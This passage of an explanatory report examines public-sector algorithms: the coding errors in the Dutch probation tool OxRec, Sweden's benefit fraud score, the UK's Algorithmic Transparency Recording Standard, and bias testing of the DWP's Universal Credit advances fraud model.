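The most serious error was that the programmers had swapped two formulas, one for people in detention and one for everybody else. As a result, OxRec's estimates were too low for people in detention and too high for everybody else. The weight for drug problems in the calculation for reoffending of any kind was also wrong, at 0.512 instead of 0.571, which made the estimated risk for drug users too low.

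The remaining fault was that the software treated people who had spent less than six months in detention as if they had not been detained. The swap happened to cancel this out, so these people got the correct formula. Repairing only the swap would therefore have given them the wrong one. The justice ministry later told parliament that the service had repaired the swap and made "some adjustments", but did not specify whether these included the six-month rule.

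The inspectors also criticised how the service had adapted the tool. Oxford's researchers had derived the weights from 37,100 people in Swedish prisons between 2001 and 2009. When they tested OxRec on 15,401 Dutch people before its introduction, it greatly overestimated their risk. They corrected this by lowering everyone's result by the same factor, but kept the Swedish weights. The Dutch version also defined eleven of the thirteen characteristics differently. In Sweden, for instance, having a job meant paid work, while the Dutch service also counted volunteering and caring for one's children.

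Two of the original questions were missing altogether. The tool assumed that nobody had a severe mental illness, such as psychosis, so its estimates were too low for people who did. For migration background, it gave every person 30.75 per cent of the weight for a migrant, because that was the share of migrants among the Swedish prisoners. This may be reasonable for predicting the average of a large group, but it makes nearly every individual estimate slightly wrong.

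Seena Fazel, who led the development of OxRec at Oxford, disputed parts of this in emails to NL Times, reported in *Probation algorithm may be discriminatory, often underestimates chance of reoffending* (2026). He stressed that the original developers had not been involved in the faulty software. He also rejected the claim that the tool relied on old Swedish data, because his team had revised it for the Dutch population and published the results. The researchers did use Dutch data to test the tool and adjust the general level of its scores, but the relative weight of each answer still came from Sweden. Fazel estimated that no more than 3 per cent of people in comparable groups have a severe mental illness, so few would be affected. The estimates for those people would still be too low.

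#### What the 21 per cent means

News reports gave OxRec's error rate as about a fifth, and DutchNews.nl wrote that the system got it wrong 20 per cent of the time. The inspectors did not compare OxRec's predictions with what people later did, so the figure is not the share of people who behaved differently from the prediction.

They simulated every possible combination of answers, more than 2.9 million, and calculated the risk for each one twice, once as the developers had intended and once as the probation service's software did it. Then they counted how often the two results fell into different categories. For reoffending of any kind, the software's category was too low in 14.4 per cent of combinations and too high in 6.7 per cent, which adds up to the 21 per cent. For violent reoffending, the total was only about 6 per cent.

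The simulation counts every combination once, however rare it is among real people, so the 21 per cent is not the share of the 43,500 yearly assessments that ended up in the wrong category. That share could be higher or lower. The inspectorate blurred this difference in its press release, *Risicovol algoritmegebruik door reclassering* (2026), when it claimed that the risk had been misjudged in about a quarter of the service's recommendations. A member of parliament repeated that figure in questions to the government.

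The same caution applies to the direction of the error. In the simulation, three-quarters of the estimates for general reoffending were too low, and most news coverage was about criminals whose risk the tool had underestimated. But the swap raised the estimates for people outside detention. If they made up most of the service's clients, overestimates may well have been more common in practice than in the simulation. Suspects and convicted people would then have borne more of the harm than the coverage suggested.

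Fazel thought the inspectorate had overstated the effect. He simulated 100,000 individuals and found an average difference in predicted risk of about 1 per cent. The inspectors found larger errors, averaging 4.9 points for underestimates of general reoffending and 6.2 for overestimates. The two results are closer than they look if Fazel let errors in opposite directions cancel out, because doing the same with the inspectors' figures gives a net underestimate of about two points. But individual errors can be large even when the average is close to zero, and some estimates at the extremes were 15 points off.

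Even with correct software, OxRec would not have been very accurate. The area under the curve, a common measure of such tools, is the chance that a randomly chosen person who reoffends has a higher score than a randomly chosen person who does not. Random scoring gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. OxRec reached 0.75 in Sweden and 0.68 in the Dutch test, which the inspectorate's scale labels "limited".

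#### How much the score mattered

The service has always said that OxRec only supports its staff. The inspectors found that the training material did not consistently present it that way. In an internal podcast, the service told staff that their judgement without OxRec was as reliable as tossing a coin. It also suggested that they might adjust their judgement if the tool's percentage was a point or two from the next category. The software prompted staff for their final judgement straight after displaying the result.

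In 78 per cent of cases the final judgement matched OxRec's category. Staff may have reached the same view without the tool, so the match doesn't prove that they followed it. The inspectors interviewed five probation workers. Some said OxRec could decide the matter when they were in doubt, and others said they could easily depart from it. An earlier study by the Vrije Universiteit Amsterdam found that the OxRec score and the person's criminal record influenced the final judgement most, though neither decided it alone.

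The inspectors also found 97 published court rulings that mentioned an OxRec estimate, and courts publish only some of their rulings. All 97 mentioned the estimate for reoffending of any kind, which had the larger errors. Nobody has established whether the errors changed any sentence.

#### The register entry

OxRec was not in the national Algorithm Register during the 2025 inspection. The service promised the inspectors to publish an entry by the end of the year. It fixed the swapped formulas before publishing the entry, so the register probably had no entry for OxRec while the error existed.

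All three organisations edited their entries on the morning of 15 December 2025, five months after the inspectorate had told their boards about the faults. The Algorithm Register's *OxRec (Oxford Risk of Recidivism Tool)* listed the status as "In use" and the starting date as April 2018. Its description of the technique included the sentence "The choice of these weights is scientifically based." The service didn't mention that its software had used a wrong weight and two swapped formulas for seven years, or that inspectors had found this. The closest it came was saying that it was repeating the Dutch validation.

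The entry was also unclear about whether the service had assessed the privacy risks. The service left the field for impact assessments empty, but further down the English version reads "DPIA (Data Protection Impact Assessment ) is carried out." The website translates entries automatically, and the Dutch original may well mean that the assessment was under way, which would fit the ministry's later statement that the service had commissioned one.

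Two of the organisations changed the status to "In development" on 11 February 2026, the day before the inspectorate published its report. The Salvation Army followed on 16 February. It removed the starting date from its entry but still wrote nothing about the faults or the pause. It also kept the statement that all the Dutch probation organisations use OxRec, which contradicted the new status.

The probation service had been open about using OxRec from the start, though. The developers had published the formula and the weights, and every report to a court stated that staff had used OxRec and gave the percentage. The inspectorate concluded that the service was transparent about its use of such tools. In principle, a defence lawyer could have recalculated a client's percentage from the published formula and noticed the error, but the inspectors mention nobody who did.

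#### The halt and what came after

The three boards learned of the first findings in July 2025, and the ministry at about the same time. The service repaired the swap that autumn. The inspectorate finished its report in December and published it on 12 February 2026, and the service stopped using OxRec that day.

At the recent rate, staff would have used the tool about 25,000 times between July and February, though with the right formulas for part of that period. Asked in parliament why the service had not stopped earlier, state secretary Van Bruggen answered that it first had to agree on new ways of working to protect the quality of its advice, and that a responsible pause before 12 February had not been possible (Tweede Kamer, *Vragen van het lid Struijs (50PLUS) aan de Staatssecretaris*, 2026). The preparation may have taken that long, but the choice of date very likely had something to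 do with publication.

There is strong evidence that the inspection caused the halt. In the ministry's reply, *Beleidsreactie onderzoek Inspectie JenV naar gebruik van algoritmes bij de reclassering* (Ministerie van Justitie en Veiligheid, 2026), Van Bruggen's predecessor, Arno Rutte, wrote that the service had decided to pause because of the report's conclusions and its own talks with the inspectors. The pause also matches the inspectorate's advice to fix the faults quickly or stop using the tool in the meantime.

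No new algorithm replaced OxRec. Probation workers still base their judgement on a structured questionnaire about nine areas of a person's life, such as housing, finances, addiction and social contacts. The service's own podcast had compared this kind of judgement to tossing a coin. A colleague's review now provides the check that OxRec was meant to provide. The service still uses its three tools for men suspected or convicted of sexual offences. The inspectors found no errors in the tools' software, though two of the tools have never been tested on a Dutch population.

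The service intends to bring OxRec back once it has made all the improvements, including a full check of the software. Rutte and Van Bruggen promised parliament an update in autumn 2026. They also accepted that nobody can work out whether the faults changed the advice in a particular case, because nobody can reconstruct how a probation worker would have judged it without the score. Westerik told the television programme Nieuwsuur that she could not rule out that people had left prison too early or received longer sentences, but thought it very unlikely.

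### The Swedish benefit fraud score

The Swedish Social Insurance Agency, Försäkringskassan, pays a benefit to parents who stay at home with a sick child. For years it used machine learning to score applications for risk, and control investigators looked into those that scored highly. An investigation is intrusive, and a parent may not be paid until it ends.

In 2018 the social insurance inspectorate reported that the score in its existing form did not treat people equally. The agency replied that the analysis was flawed and kept using the score. Two years later a data protection officer who had worked for the agency warned that it had no legal basis for profiling people in this way, but the agency continued to do so.

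Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper Svenska Dagbladet reopened the case in November 2024. The agency had refused to give the reporters much information, so they analysed the inspectorate's data on people the agency had investigated in 2017. They found that the score had flagged women, people with a foreign background, people on low incomes and people without a university degree more often than others. Amnesty International called on the agency to stop at once, and Sweden's data protection authority opened an inquiry. The agency has since stopped using the score.

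The agency had known the substance of the criticism since 2018, and the journalists' evidence came from the same period. The difference was that the whole country could now read about it and a regulator with the power to impose a ban was asking questions. The press coverage prompted the regulator's interest, so it makes little sense to ask which of the two was decisive.

### Why Rotterdam was quick and the others slow

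| | Rotterdam | OxRec | Sweden |
|---|---|---|---|
| First public warning | April 2021, from the city's audit office | June 2020, from a law professor | 2018, from the social insurance inspectorate |
| Agency's first answer | Accepted all recommendations | Denied that the tool profiled by ethnicity | Called the analysis flawed |
| Later pressure | None needed | Inspection, 2025 | Journalists and data protection authority, from November 2024 |
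| End of use | 2021, suspended | 12 February 2026, paused | After the journalists' investigation |
| Time from first warning | Under nine months | Five years and seven months | About six years or more |

Access to the algorithm does not explain the order in which the scores were stopped. Rotterdam acted on a warning that its score could be biased, before any outsider had measured the bias. The Swedish inspectorate had data on real cases, and the agency still refused. But access did determine what people could find out about OxRec. Van Dijck worked from published material and could not have discovered the swap, which inspectors found only when they read the code.

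The type of fault seems to matter more. OxRec allows a fairly clean comparison, because the same organisations had to deal with two different complaints about the same tool. They repaired the swap within months of hearing about it. The published formula was enough to settle that complaint, and nobody at the service had an interest in defending a programming error. An agency can argue for a long time about whether using a neighbourhood score is justified, and that dispute has run since 2020. In 2026 Rutte still wanted the service to investigate whether the score discriminated, although the inspectorate considered its current use unlawful. Van Bruggen maintained that using such factors can be justified under strict conditions.

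Press attention helped in all three cases but was not enough on its own. Trouw's 2020 report led to questions in parliament within a week, but the minister dealt with them in one letter. Coverage in 2021, 2024 and 2026 was backed by an official finding, or at least an analysis of real data, and came after the childcare benefits scandal had shown politicians how badly such stories can end.

None of the three bodies that inspected these scores could order an agency to switch one off. The Dutch justice inspectorate called it "logical" to set OxRec aside if a quick repair proved impossible, and added that it had not studied how this would affect the probation service's work. A data protection authority can order a score switched off, which probably explains why the Swedish agency took the authority's inquiry more seriously than the Swedish inspectorate's report. The AI Act might one day provide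 another legal means of stopping OxRec. The Dutch inspectorate regards the tool as a high-risk AI system that must meet most of the act's requirements from August 2030. The probation service had decided that OxRec was not AI because it doesn't keep learning. In *Wat valt onder de AI-verordening?*, Bijlsma, Bex and colleagues use OxRec as their example when they ask where traditional statistics ends and AI begins.

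OxRec was also harder to stop than Rotterdam's score. Rotterdam could go on checking welfare recipients without a model, so an alderman who paused the score mainly gave up some efficiency. OxRec was a compulsory step in every report that the probation service wrote, and prosecutors, judges and the prison service all expected its result. The service told the inspectors that stopping would have very harmful consequences for its work. Yet when it did stop, it used reviews by colleagues instead. Knowing that this was possible would have been useful in 2020, when Van Dijck raised his objection.

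## The United Kingdom's transparency records

In 2025 the Dutch government decided that it was too early for a legal duty to register algorithms. In February 2024 the British government had required its own departments to describe their algorithms in public, but without passing a law. Departments fill in a form called the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) and publish it on GOV.UK, the government's website. Each completed form is a "record", the British equivalent of an entry in the Dutch register.

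### The form and the pilot

In 2020, when Covid-19 prevented British pupils from sitting their exams, an algorithm that estimated their grades unfairly favoured those at private schools. *Designing transparency for government AI*, an article on the OECD's AI website, lists this among the cases that show why a transparency standard was needed. The Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (CDEI), a government advisory body, recommended more public sector transparency in its review of bias in algorithms. The government then promised this in its open government plan for 2021 to 2023, according to the Open Government Partnership's *United Kingdom digital governance story*.

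Before the UK published its first record, the research company BritainThinks asked members of the public what they would want to know. In *Complete transparency, complete simplicity* (2021), BritainThinks reported that participants wanted as much information as possible on a website, but expected journalists and researchers to read it for them and raise any concerns. It concluded that publication might slightly increase public understanding and trust, and that very few people would engage with the topic.

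The government published the form in November 2021. Data in government's *What is our new Algorithmic Transparency Standard* (2021) describes its two tiers. The first briefly explains how and why an organisation uses a tool and where to find out more. The second covers who is responsible, how the tool works, how it fits into a decision, what human oversight there is, the data, and the risks and impact assessments. The original idea was to supply the second tier only on request, but both are now public. Pi, Li and Singh point out in *Understanding the Role of Algorithm Registers in AI Governance Through Comparative Analysis* (2026) that the UK uses one form for every kind of tool, whereas companies in China complete a different self-assessment for each type of algorithm.

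The pilot began in January 2022. According to CDEI's *Piloting the national algorithmic transparency standard* (2022), each team had an introductory session and a workshop, drafted its record with help from officials, and attended another workshop to discuss the experience before publishing. The first records appeared in June 2022. One described QCovid, a model that estimated patients' risk from Covid-19. Health officials had used it sixteen months earlier, in February 2021, to add people to the list of patients who should shield.

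### Who must publish, and what they may leave out

The government announced the requirement on 6 February 2024 and published the detailed rules, the *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) Mandatory Scope and Exemptions Policy* (2024), on 17 December. The rules cover all government departments, and agencies that provide public services or routinely deal with the public. The requirement applied first to sixteen ministerial departments and the tax authority. The government recommends the form to councils and police forces but does not require them to use it, according to the Government Digital Service's *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard Hub*.

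A department has to publish a record if a tool deals directly with the public or significantly influences decisions that affect people. Whether a record is needed depends more on how the tool is used than on its technology. For example, software that turns handwriting into text needs a record when officials use it to read application forms, because it might misread some people's handwriting and harm their chances, but not when archivists use it to digitise old documents. A tool that scores the risk that a detainee will come to harm also needs a record. A model that forecasts demand for a service does not, and neither does a civil servant's use of Microsoft Copilot to summarise a meeting.

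The duty starts when a tool reaches the pilot stage. When a department retires a tool that has a record, it must change the status to "Retired", but the policy does not require it to give a reason or a date.

The policy's exemptions draw on freedom of information law. Officials publish whatever they would release if somebody requested the full internal version of a record. They remove any part they would black out, or make it vaguer, and they publish nothing if they would refuse even to confirm that the tool exists. The policy describes such cases as rare. It also says that departments should not rely too much on commercial secrecy, since companies that want to sell to the public sector should accept this degree of openness. But as with the Dutch exemption for fraud profiles, officials apply the test to their own tools, and outsiders cannot see which records they withheld completely.

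The policy contains no penalty. Pi and colleagues add that a department can use a tool it has not registered, that nobody outside the department checks its records, and that each organisation decides which changes are big enough to require an update. They cite a House of Lords committee, which wrote in 2022 that a reliable register would need regular review and some form of penalty for missing or incomplete entries. After the government published its AI white paper in March 2023, a member of the Lords asked about a legal duty. According to Parallel Parliament, a website that republishes parliamentary questions, the government answered that the standard was still maturing and evolving. The present requirement rests on the approval of permanent secretaries, the civil servants who run the departments, rather than on law.

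### From six records to more than 130

Public bodies published six or seven records in two years of voluntary use. The campaign group Public Law Project counted seven in *Ministers urged to amend data bill and make government AI transparent*, and none came from the Home Office or the Department for Work and Pensions, although both used the kind of tool the form was meant for.

For most of 2024 the requirement made almost no difference. The Responsible Tech Adoption Unit's *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard* (2024) announced a new searchable repository and a revised form in March, but in November newspapers reported that no Whitehall department had registered a tool since the requirement began. A spokesperson for the science department, which ran the standard, replied that a number of records were "due to be published shortly", according to Burges Salmon's *How is AI being used in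 UK government*. On 14 December several departments published records, including one for a transport department chatbot and one for a calculator that the Department for Work and Pensions uses to estimate people's retirement income. The calculator is much less sensitive than the models the department uses to look for benefit fraud.

The news reports may have hurried the departments, but they can't have been the only cause. A record takes weeks to draft and agree, so the departments must already have been working on most of the records in this batch. The scope policy came out three days after the batch, which suggests that officials had been preparing both together.

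The number of records reached 33 in January 2025, according to a parliamentary committee's report cited in LBC's *Out-of-date government IT systems ‘hampering public sector adoption of AI’*. Sarah Munby, the science department's most senior official, told the committee that month that "there's more to do on transparency" (Computer Weekly's *DSIT permanent secretary says more AI transparency needed*). By May there were 59 records, 53 of them less than a year old, according to Data in government's *Making the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) mandatory across government* (2025).

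By then the team had asked each organisation to map all its tools that fell within the rules. In July 2025 the Government Digital Service (GDS), the part of the science department that now runs the standard, began offering public bodies tailored help with this. It also gave departments until the end of 2025 to publish a record for every tool they had identified by March 2025, and GDS reports that they did.

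There were 125 records in the spring of 2026, 133 in June and July, and 136 in August, when Tesseract's *The closest thing to a public register of government AI* collected them all. Growth had slowed from about six records a month to fewer than three. GOV.UK's technical documentation gives a higher count under *Document type*, with 155 transparency record pages in the site's search index in both June and November 2026. It does not explain the difference, which may come from pages that the public listing leaves out.

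The invitation to publish produced only a handful of records in two years, and the requirement alone produced only a handful in its first ten months. Many more records arrived once officials had defined the scope, approached the departments and set a deadline. The Dutch register also grew faster as its deadline approached. Both increases happened without a law, which is relevant to the Dutch debate over a legal duty.

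### How many tools are missing

The records published by the end of 2025 cannot give "a full picture" of how central government services use data and algorithms, although GDS says they do. The deadline did not apply to agencies, which run many of the services people deal with, such as prisons and the land registry. It also did not cover any tool that a department introduced after March 2025 or had failed to identify. The government has not published an estimate of how many tools should have a record.

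Outside figures give only a rough idea of how complete the records are. Compare the Cloud's *Every UK Government Department Now Uses AI* reports that all 30 departments in a survey now use AI, up from 81 per cent a year earlier. Much of this use probably needs no record, because it is staff drafting and summarising text. Tesseract's 136 records come from 73 public bodies, an average of fewer than two each. No organisation has more than six, and one of the two with six is the Department for Work and Pensions, which pays benefits and pensions to millions of people. Six seems few, but nobody outside the department can show that it should have more.

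Public Law Project keeps its own register, Tracking Automated Government. Das and Guha found hardly any overlap between the government's records and the European database Public Sector Tech Watch, so together they may describe as many as 260 British systems. But the European database also covers bodies that do not have to publish records, so the difference between the two lists does not measure how many departments and agencies broke the rules.

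The voluntary Dutch register was about eleven times as large as the British one in June 2026. Municipalities account for much of the difference, and the Dutch register also includes very simple programs. The British register has a few records that the policy probably does not require, such as those for the science department's internal chatbot on staff matters and the Met Office's weather-forecasting supercomputer.

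Das and Guha found that British bodies had filled in nearly every field compared in their records, while Dutch bodies had filled in about 84 per cent. This may slightly overstate how complete the British records are, because the policy tells officials to write "EXEMPT" and a reason in any field they want to withhold, and the count presumably treats such a field as filled in. Still, the main weakness of the British system is missing records rather than empty fields.

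### A visa tool and a police tool

Around the end of 2024, in the first wave after the requirement, the Home Office published a record for the Complexity Application Routing Solution (Visits), or CARS(V), software that helps sort visitor visa applications. The summary in the repository, *Algorithmic transparency records*, describes a "semi-automated workflow routing solution" that uses applicants' "declared attributes", meaning what they state about themselves, to identify how complex an application is likely to be. The summary does not specify which attributes the software uses.

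The Home Office used to sort the same applications with a program called the Streaming Tool. According to EIN, a news service on immigration law, the Joint Council for the Welfare of Immigrants and the digital rights group Foxglove took legal action, arguing that the tool discriminated by nationality and so broke the Equality Act. The Home Office stopped using it on 3 August 2020, fifteen months before the ATRS existed, and replaced it with the system that became CARS(V).

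David Neal, then the chief inspector of borders and immigration, examined the new system and found it to be mostly working well. In May 2023 the Home Office issued new staff guidance, *Complexity Application Routing Solution (Visits) (CARS(V))* (2023), which amended the routing process and gave the tool its present name. The inspection and at least one revision came before the transparency record, and the lawsuit came before the withdrawal. The record played no part in the lawsuit, though lawyers may find it useful in a future dispute.

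Seema Malhotra, answering for the Home Office, told parliament that neither system used AI (Parallel Parliament, *Visas*, 2024). The standard still covers CARS(V) because it applies to complex algorithms of any kind. If the register were limited to AI, the Home Office could have left out one of its most disputed tools.

Hampshire and Thames Valley Police published the other record in 2022, while they were still developing the tool it describes, the Domestic Abuse Risk Assessment Tool (DARAT). The tool was meant to help officers judge how likely someone was to suffer further domestic abuse. The police also hoped to use it to identify offenders who posed a danger to several victims and to test which interventions work best.

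In this detailed record, the police describe the data they used to build the tool, list 46 risk factors, name the detective chief inspector responsible and give an email address for the developers. A researcher could check whether any of the 46 factors might stand in for poverty or ethnicity.

The police did not include an impact assessment in the record, but promised one before they put the tool into use. By 2025 they had not added it or recorded any change of plan, according to Pi and colleagues. Pi and colleagues learned from other sources, including an Amnesty International UK report on predictive policing, that the police had put DARAT on hold. The record doesn't mention this, so a reader would think that the police were still preparing to use the tool. The police had no firm duty to correct the record, since the requirement doesn't cover police forces. Even for departments, the policy's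 rule is about retired tools, not paused ones. Pi and colleagues don't give a reason for the pause or connect it with the record.

### Readers and writers

The Amnesty report is the best example of someone using the records. Pi and colleagues cite it to show that campaigners can use registration data to investigate the government's algorithms. In 2021, the public had expected experts to use the records this way. But the two police records in the repository could have supplied only a small part of the information for a national investigation.

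The science department, DSIT, confirmed in its *Response* to a freedom of information request that police forces had submitted two records, DARAT and an exploratory analysis of sexual convictions by West Midlands Police. A study of police views, summarised in The Living Library's *The UK Algorithmic Transparency Standard*, found that officers thought transparency achievable and potentially rewarding, because it would let them show that they use technology competently. Reluctance on principle therefore does not seem to explain why forces submitted so few records. But officers also feared that people would misjudge the dangers, especially if nobody compared the algorithm with how police made the same decisions before. Without a requirement to publish, that fear may be enough to stop a force from doing so.

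Campaigners' main complaint is that nobody can scrutinise opaque systems or hold those who run them to account. Public Law Project made this complaint in a letter to ministers and asked them to address it by amending a data bill. The government has kept to its administrative route. In February 2026, the minister Ian Murray was asked whether the government had a register of AI systems across government, and he pointed to the ATRS and its phased rollout, according to Parallel Parliament's *Government Departments* (2026).

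The government has tried to reduce the work that the records create for officials. It exempted small agencies that have little contact with the public, and based the exemptions on a law that officials already apply every day. The 2024 version of the form separated questions about the model from questions about the data, to make it easier to describe a purchased model that several teams use for different purposes. The 2025 version reworded the questions so that teams would spend less time redrafting. Neither revision is likely to make a record more useful to the person affected by a decision.

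Writing a record might also improve a tool, as Nieuwenhuizen suggested for the Dutch register. Think Digital Partners' *Lifting the veil* (2025) describes the form as making departments state exactly what their algorithms are for. The mapping exercise must have revealed tools that senior managers in some departments had not known about. But as with the Dutch agencies, the evidence shows only that departments took stock of their tools. No department has described finding and fixing a fault while filling in the form.

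*Opening up our code and logic for algorithmic decision making* (2022), a blog post by the GOV.UK team, discusses openness and the algorithm that chooses related links for pages on the site. A reader whose team managed some of those pages commented that the algorithm had added unrelated links, and asked whether the developers wanted to hear about such cases. Max Froumentin replied that departments could ask GOV.UK's content designers to change or replace the links. The reader had noticed the fault on the pages, and the remedy was to correct individual links by hand. The exchange shows what a register could do if readers could post questions under each record and officials had to answer them in public. The *Algorithmic transparency records* page instead links to a feedback form, and readers cannot see what others have sent.

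### The evaluation of March 2026

In May 2025 the ATRS team promised to assess whether the records were achieving its aims. GDS lists the result in a two-sentence entry under March 2026 on its public roadmap. It says it analysed published records to determine how well they increase public understanding of the government's algorithmic tools and trust in its use of them, and that this gave it insights for future reporting.

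GDS does not state there how many records it analysed, how it chose or judged them, or whether understanding and trust had risen. Analysing the records could show whether they are clear and complete, but to find out whether they increase trust, GDS would have to ask people, ideally some who had read a record and some who had not. Until it publishes such results, the best evidence on the public's reaction is the BritainThinks study, which predates the records and predicted a slight effect.

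As GDS describes it, the evaluation was also about the public rather than the tools, so even a clear finding that the records increase trust would not show whether any department had changed an algorithm. GDS lists no such change among the programme's achievements. Pi and colleagues did not look for one, because they set out to compare what registers are for, not how well they work.

Two other projects may come closer to an answer. CEIMIA, a Canadian research centre, has reviewed the standard with the science department, and the government is considering its recommendations for a future version. The department is also interviewing public sector teams about how they handle writing a record, according to *Designing transparency for government AI*. Those interviews are the most likely place to find any case in which filling in the form led a team to repair its tool.

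## The UK audit office and the welfare department's fraud models

The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) uses machine learning to look for benefit fraud. Its accounts and the auditors' report on them first confirmed this publicly in July 2022. Until then the department had refused many freedom of information requests for details, according to the Public Law Project's *DWP accounts reveal algorithm used to stop Universal Credit payments*. The department published a transparency record for the model more than three years after the accounts.

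The National Audit Office judges every year whether the department spent its money as parliament intended. In the *Report on Accounts* (2026), the office's head gave the spending only qualified approval for the 38th year in a row, because of fraud and error in benefits. The Public Accounts Committee, a group of MPs, questions officials about the auditors' findings and makes recommendations to which the government has to reply. The department therefore faces the same questioners every year, unlike most of the Dutch agencies that the Netherlands Court of Audit examined in 2022.

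### How the advances model works

People who claim Universal Credit, the main benefit for people of working age, can ask for an advance, an interest-free loan that the department recovers from later payments. By mid-2019, according to a National Audit Office investigation, the press was reporting that people obtained advances with false details or someone else's identity. The Public Accounts Committee told the department to make progress against this fraud. The National Audit Office's *Report on Accounts* (2022) explains that the department tried out a risk model as part of its response.

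The department trained an algorithm on past claims and fraud cases to give each new request for an advance a risk score. If the score is above a threshold, the department holds back the money and sends the request to a caseworker. The caseworker reviews the evidence, may ask the claimant for more, and approves or rejects the request. The caseworker does not see the score or know that the algorithm picked the request.

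The department also sends caseworkers some requests that the model rated as low-risk, so that they do not assume every case is fraudulent. It also needs these requests because the caseworkers' decisions go back into the training data, and if they reviewed only high-risk requests, nobody would find out which frauds the model missed.

The model has screened live requests since May 2022. After a hearing in December 2025, the Department for Work and Pensions told the committee that caseworkers had rejected about 7,000 flagged requests over three years, saving less than £5 million. The National Audit Office's *Tackling benefit overpayments due to fraud and error* (2025) puts the saving at £4.4 million, about a thousandth of what all the department's counter-fraud work saved in the same period. The department has no estimate of what the model costs.

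The department argues that its tighter controls as a whole prevented much more fraud, and that the model helped to more than halve the problem. Its published estimates of overpaid advances are £20 million to £85 million for 2021–22 and up to £60 million for 2024–25. These ranges overlap, so they cannot confirm a fall of that size.

### Three years of asking for the bias tests

The auditors warned of the risk of bias in the same 2022 report that confirmed the model's existence. The department had checked only three groups to see whether the model wrongly flagged them more often than others, and the results were inconclusive. After a committee report that year, the department promised to tell parliament every year how its data analytics affected vulnerable claimants and groups protected by equality law.

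A year later the department had piloted four more models, aimed at undeclared partners, self-employed earnings, savings and housing. Its ability to test for bias was still limited, because some claimants skip the optional questions about their background and the department kept some personal data off its analytics system for security reasons. The National Audit Office's *Report on Accounts* (2023) recommended that the department commit to regularly publishing summaries of its bias assessments and of any effect on customer service. UKAuthority's *NAO raises questions over DWP use of machine learning* reported that the department was already running a weekly fairness analysis because of some evidence of bias involving older claimants.

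The committee returned to the subject in December 2023, partly on evidence from the Public Law Project. It concluded that the department had "not yet done enough to understand the impact of machine learning", as quoted in the Public Law Project's *DWP needs to assess bias in its automated systems, says committee*. Neil Couling, the department's director general for fraud, had promised MPs that analysts from outside the model's team would oversee the tests. He also promised analyses fit for publication in the next annual accounts, according to The Stack's *Don’t worry about machine learning bias, DWP tells concerned MPs*.

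The department carried out an analysis in February 2024 but withheld the results, saying they would help fraudsters. In its annual report that July, it said only that the results raised no immediate concerns of discrimination or unfair treatment. In the Public Law Project's *DWP’s annual report leaves many questions about AI and automation unanswered*, the campaigners accused the department of breaking its promise and published a letter threatening legal action on behalf of the Work Rights Centre, a charity.

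In December 2024 the Public Law Project obtained the 11-page analysis under freedom of information law. That month an MP asked for the equality impact assessment the department had done before introducing the model. The minister, Andrew Western, refused, saying that publishing it would undermine the model as a fraud control, according to Parallel Parliament's *Department for Work and Pensions* (2024).

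In January 2025 the committee asked the department to share the 2024 results. The department briefed the committee's members in private in June. On 17 July 2025 it published its first detailed fairness analysis, covering 2024–25.

### Whom the model over-selected

Computer Weekly's *DWP 'fairness analysis' reveals bias in AI fraud detection system* reports that the February 2024 analysis found statistically significant differences by age, disability, marital status and nationality. The July 2025 analysis, the Department for Work and Pensions' *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), gives the size and direction of the differences. For each group, the department calculated two ratios: how often the model flagged the group's requests compared with a reference group, and how often a flag proved correct. It counted a flag as correct if the caseworker refused the advance.

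| Group | Reference group | Likelihood of a flag | Likelihood that a flag is correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 16 to 24 | Aged 35 to 44 | 1.67 | 1.21 |
| Aged 25 to 34 | Aged 35 to 44 | 1.13 | 1.22 |
| Aged 45 to 54 | Aged 35 to 44 | 1.35 | 0.86 |
| Aged 55 to 65 | Aged 35 to 44 | 2.80 | 0.58 |
| Aged 66 and over | Aged 35 to 44 | 49.24 | 0.23 |
| Non-UK nationals | UK nationals | 2.27 | 0.97 |
| Couples | Single claimants | 0.83 | 0.24 |
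| Reported an illness | Reported none | 0.37 | 0.55 |

The figure for people aged 66 and over comes from only 0.1 per cent of the data, because few people of that age can claim Universal Credit. The result for those aged 55 to 65 is more reliable. The model flagged their requests almost three times as often as requests from people aged 35 to 44, and its flags were correct much less often. Age is one of the model's inputs because it can affect the size of an advance.

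Whether the model treated non-UK nationals fairly depends on the measure of fairness, as with Amsterdam's Smart Check. Its flags were about as likely to be correct for non-UK nationals as for UK nationals, so by that measure it treated the two groups alike. But it flagged non-UK nationals' requests more than twice as often, so it also wrongly flagged more than twice as large a share of them.

The department calls a result good if both ratios point the same way. Couples pass this lenient test because the model flagged them slightly less often than single claimants, yet a flag on a couple was correct only about a quarter as often. The department also published only ratios, so readers can't work out how many legitimate claimants the model delayed.

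The department concluded that there was minimal concern of discrimination, mainly because an official reviews every flagged request and makes the decision. This protects claimants from being refused by software, and it helps that the official doesn't know the score. But by the time the official sees a flagged request, the money is on hold and the claimant may have to find extra evidence. The median delay for flagged requests that officials then approved was one day, the same as for other fraud checks. That is short, but these claimants asked for money because they needed it at once.

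The department tested for discrimination by age but not by the other eight characteristics that equality law protects, because too few of the people the model flagged had answered the optional questions about them. Amnesty International told the committee that the department may have created systems that nobody can test for discrimination, and that the department used this as an excuse, according to Civil Service World's *What is the cost of DWP's UC anti-fraud algorithm?*.

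#### What changed afterwards

The department promised to retrain the model and then check whether the differences by age and nationality had narrowed. It described retraining as part of routine maintenance. In October 2025 the auditors still described these improvements as planned, and they did not mention machine learning in their July 2026 report on the accounts. That same month the department wrote to the committee about an assessment of the model's effectiveness (Public Accounts Committee, *Letter from the Permanent Secretary at the Department for Work and Pensions*, 2026).

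The Department for Work and Pensions has published somewhat more about the model. Its transparency record, *Universal Credit Advances Model*, gives the model's purpose, type and benefits, but the department withheld the model's architecture under freedom of information law.

In July 2025 the advances model was the only one the department used at scale, Western told parliament (Parallel Parliament, *Social Security Benefits*, 2025). In October the auditors listed four others in development: three of the pilots from 2022–23 and a newer model meant to help find errors in existing claims. The list no longer included the housing pilot, and the auditors did not explain why.

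The privacy group Big Brother Watch obtained internal papers on the pilot models and reported differences between groups in several of the models. It added in *Secretive DWP Welfare Algorithms Put Millions’ Rights at Risk* that the department had gone to court to keep details of the advances model's data risks secret.

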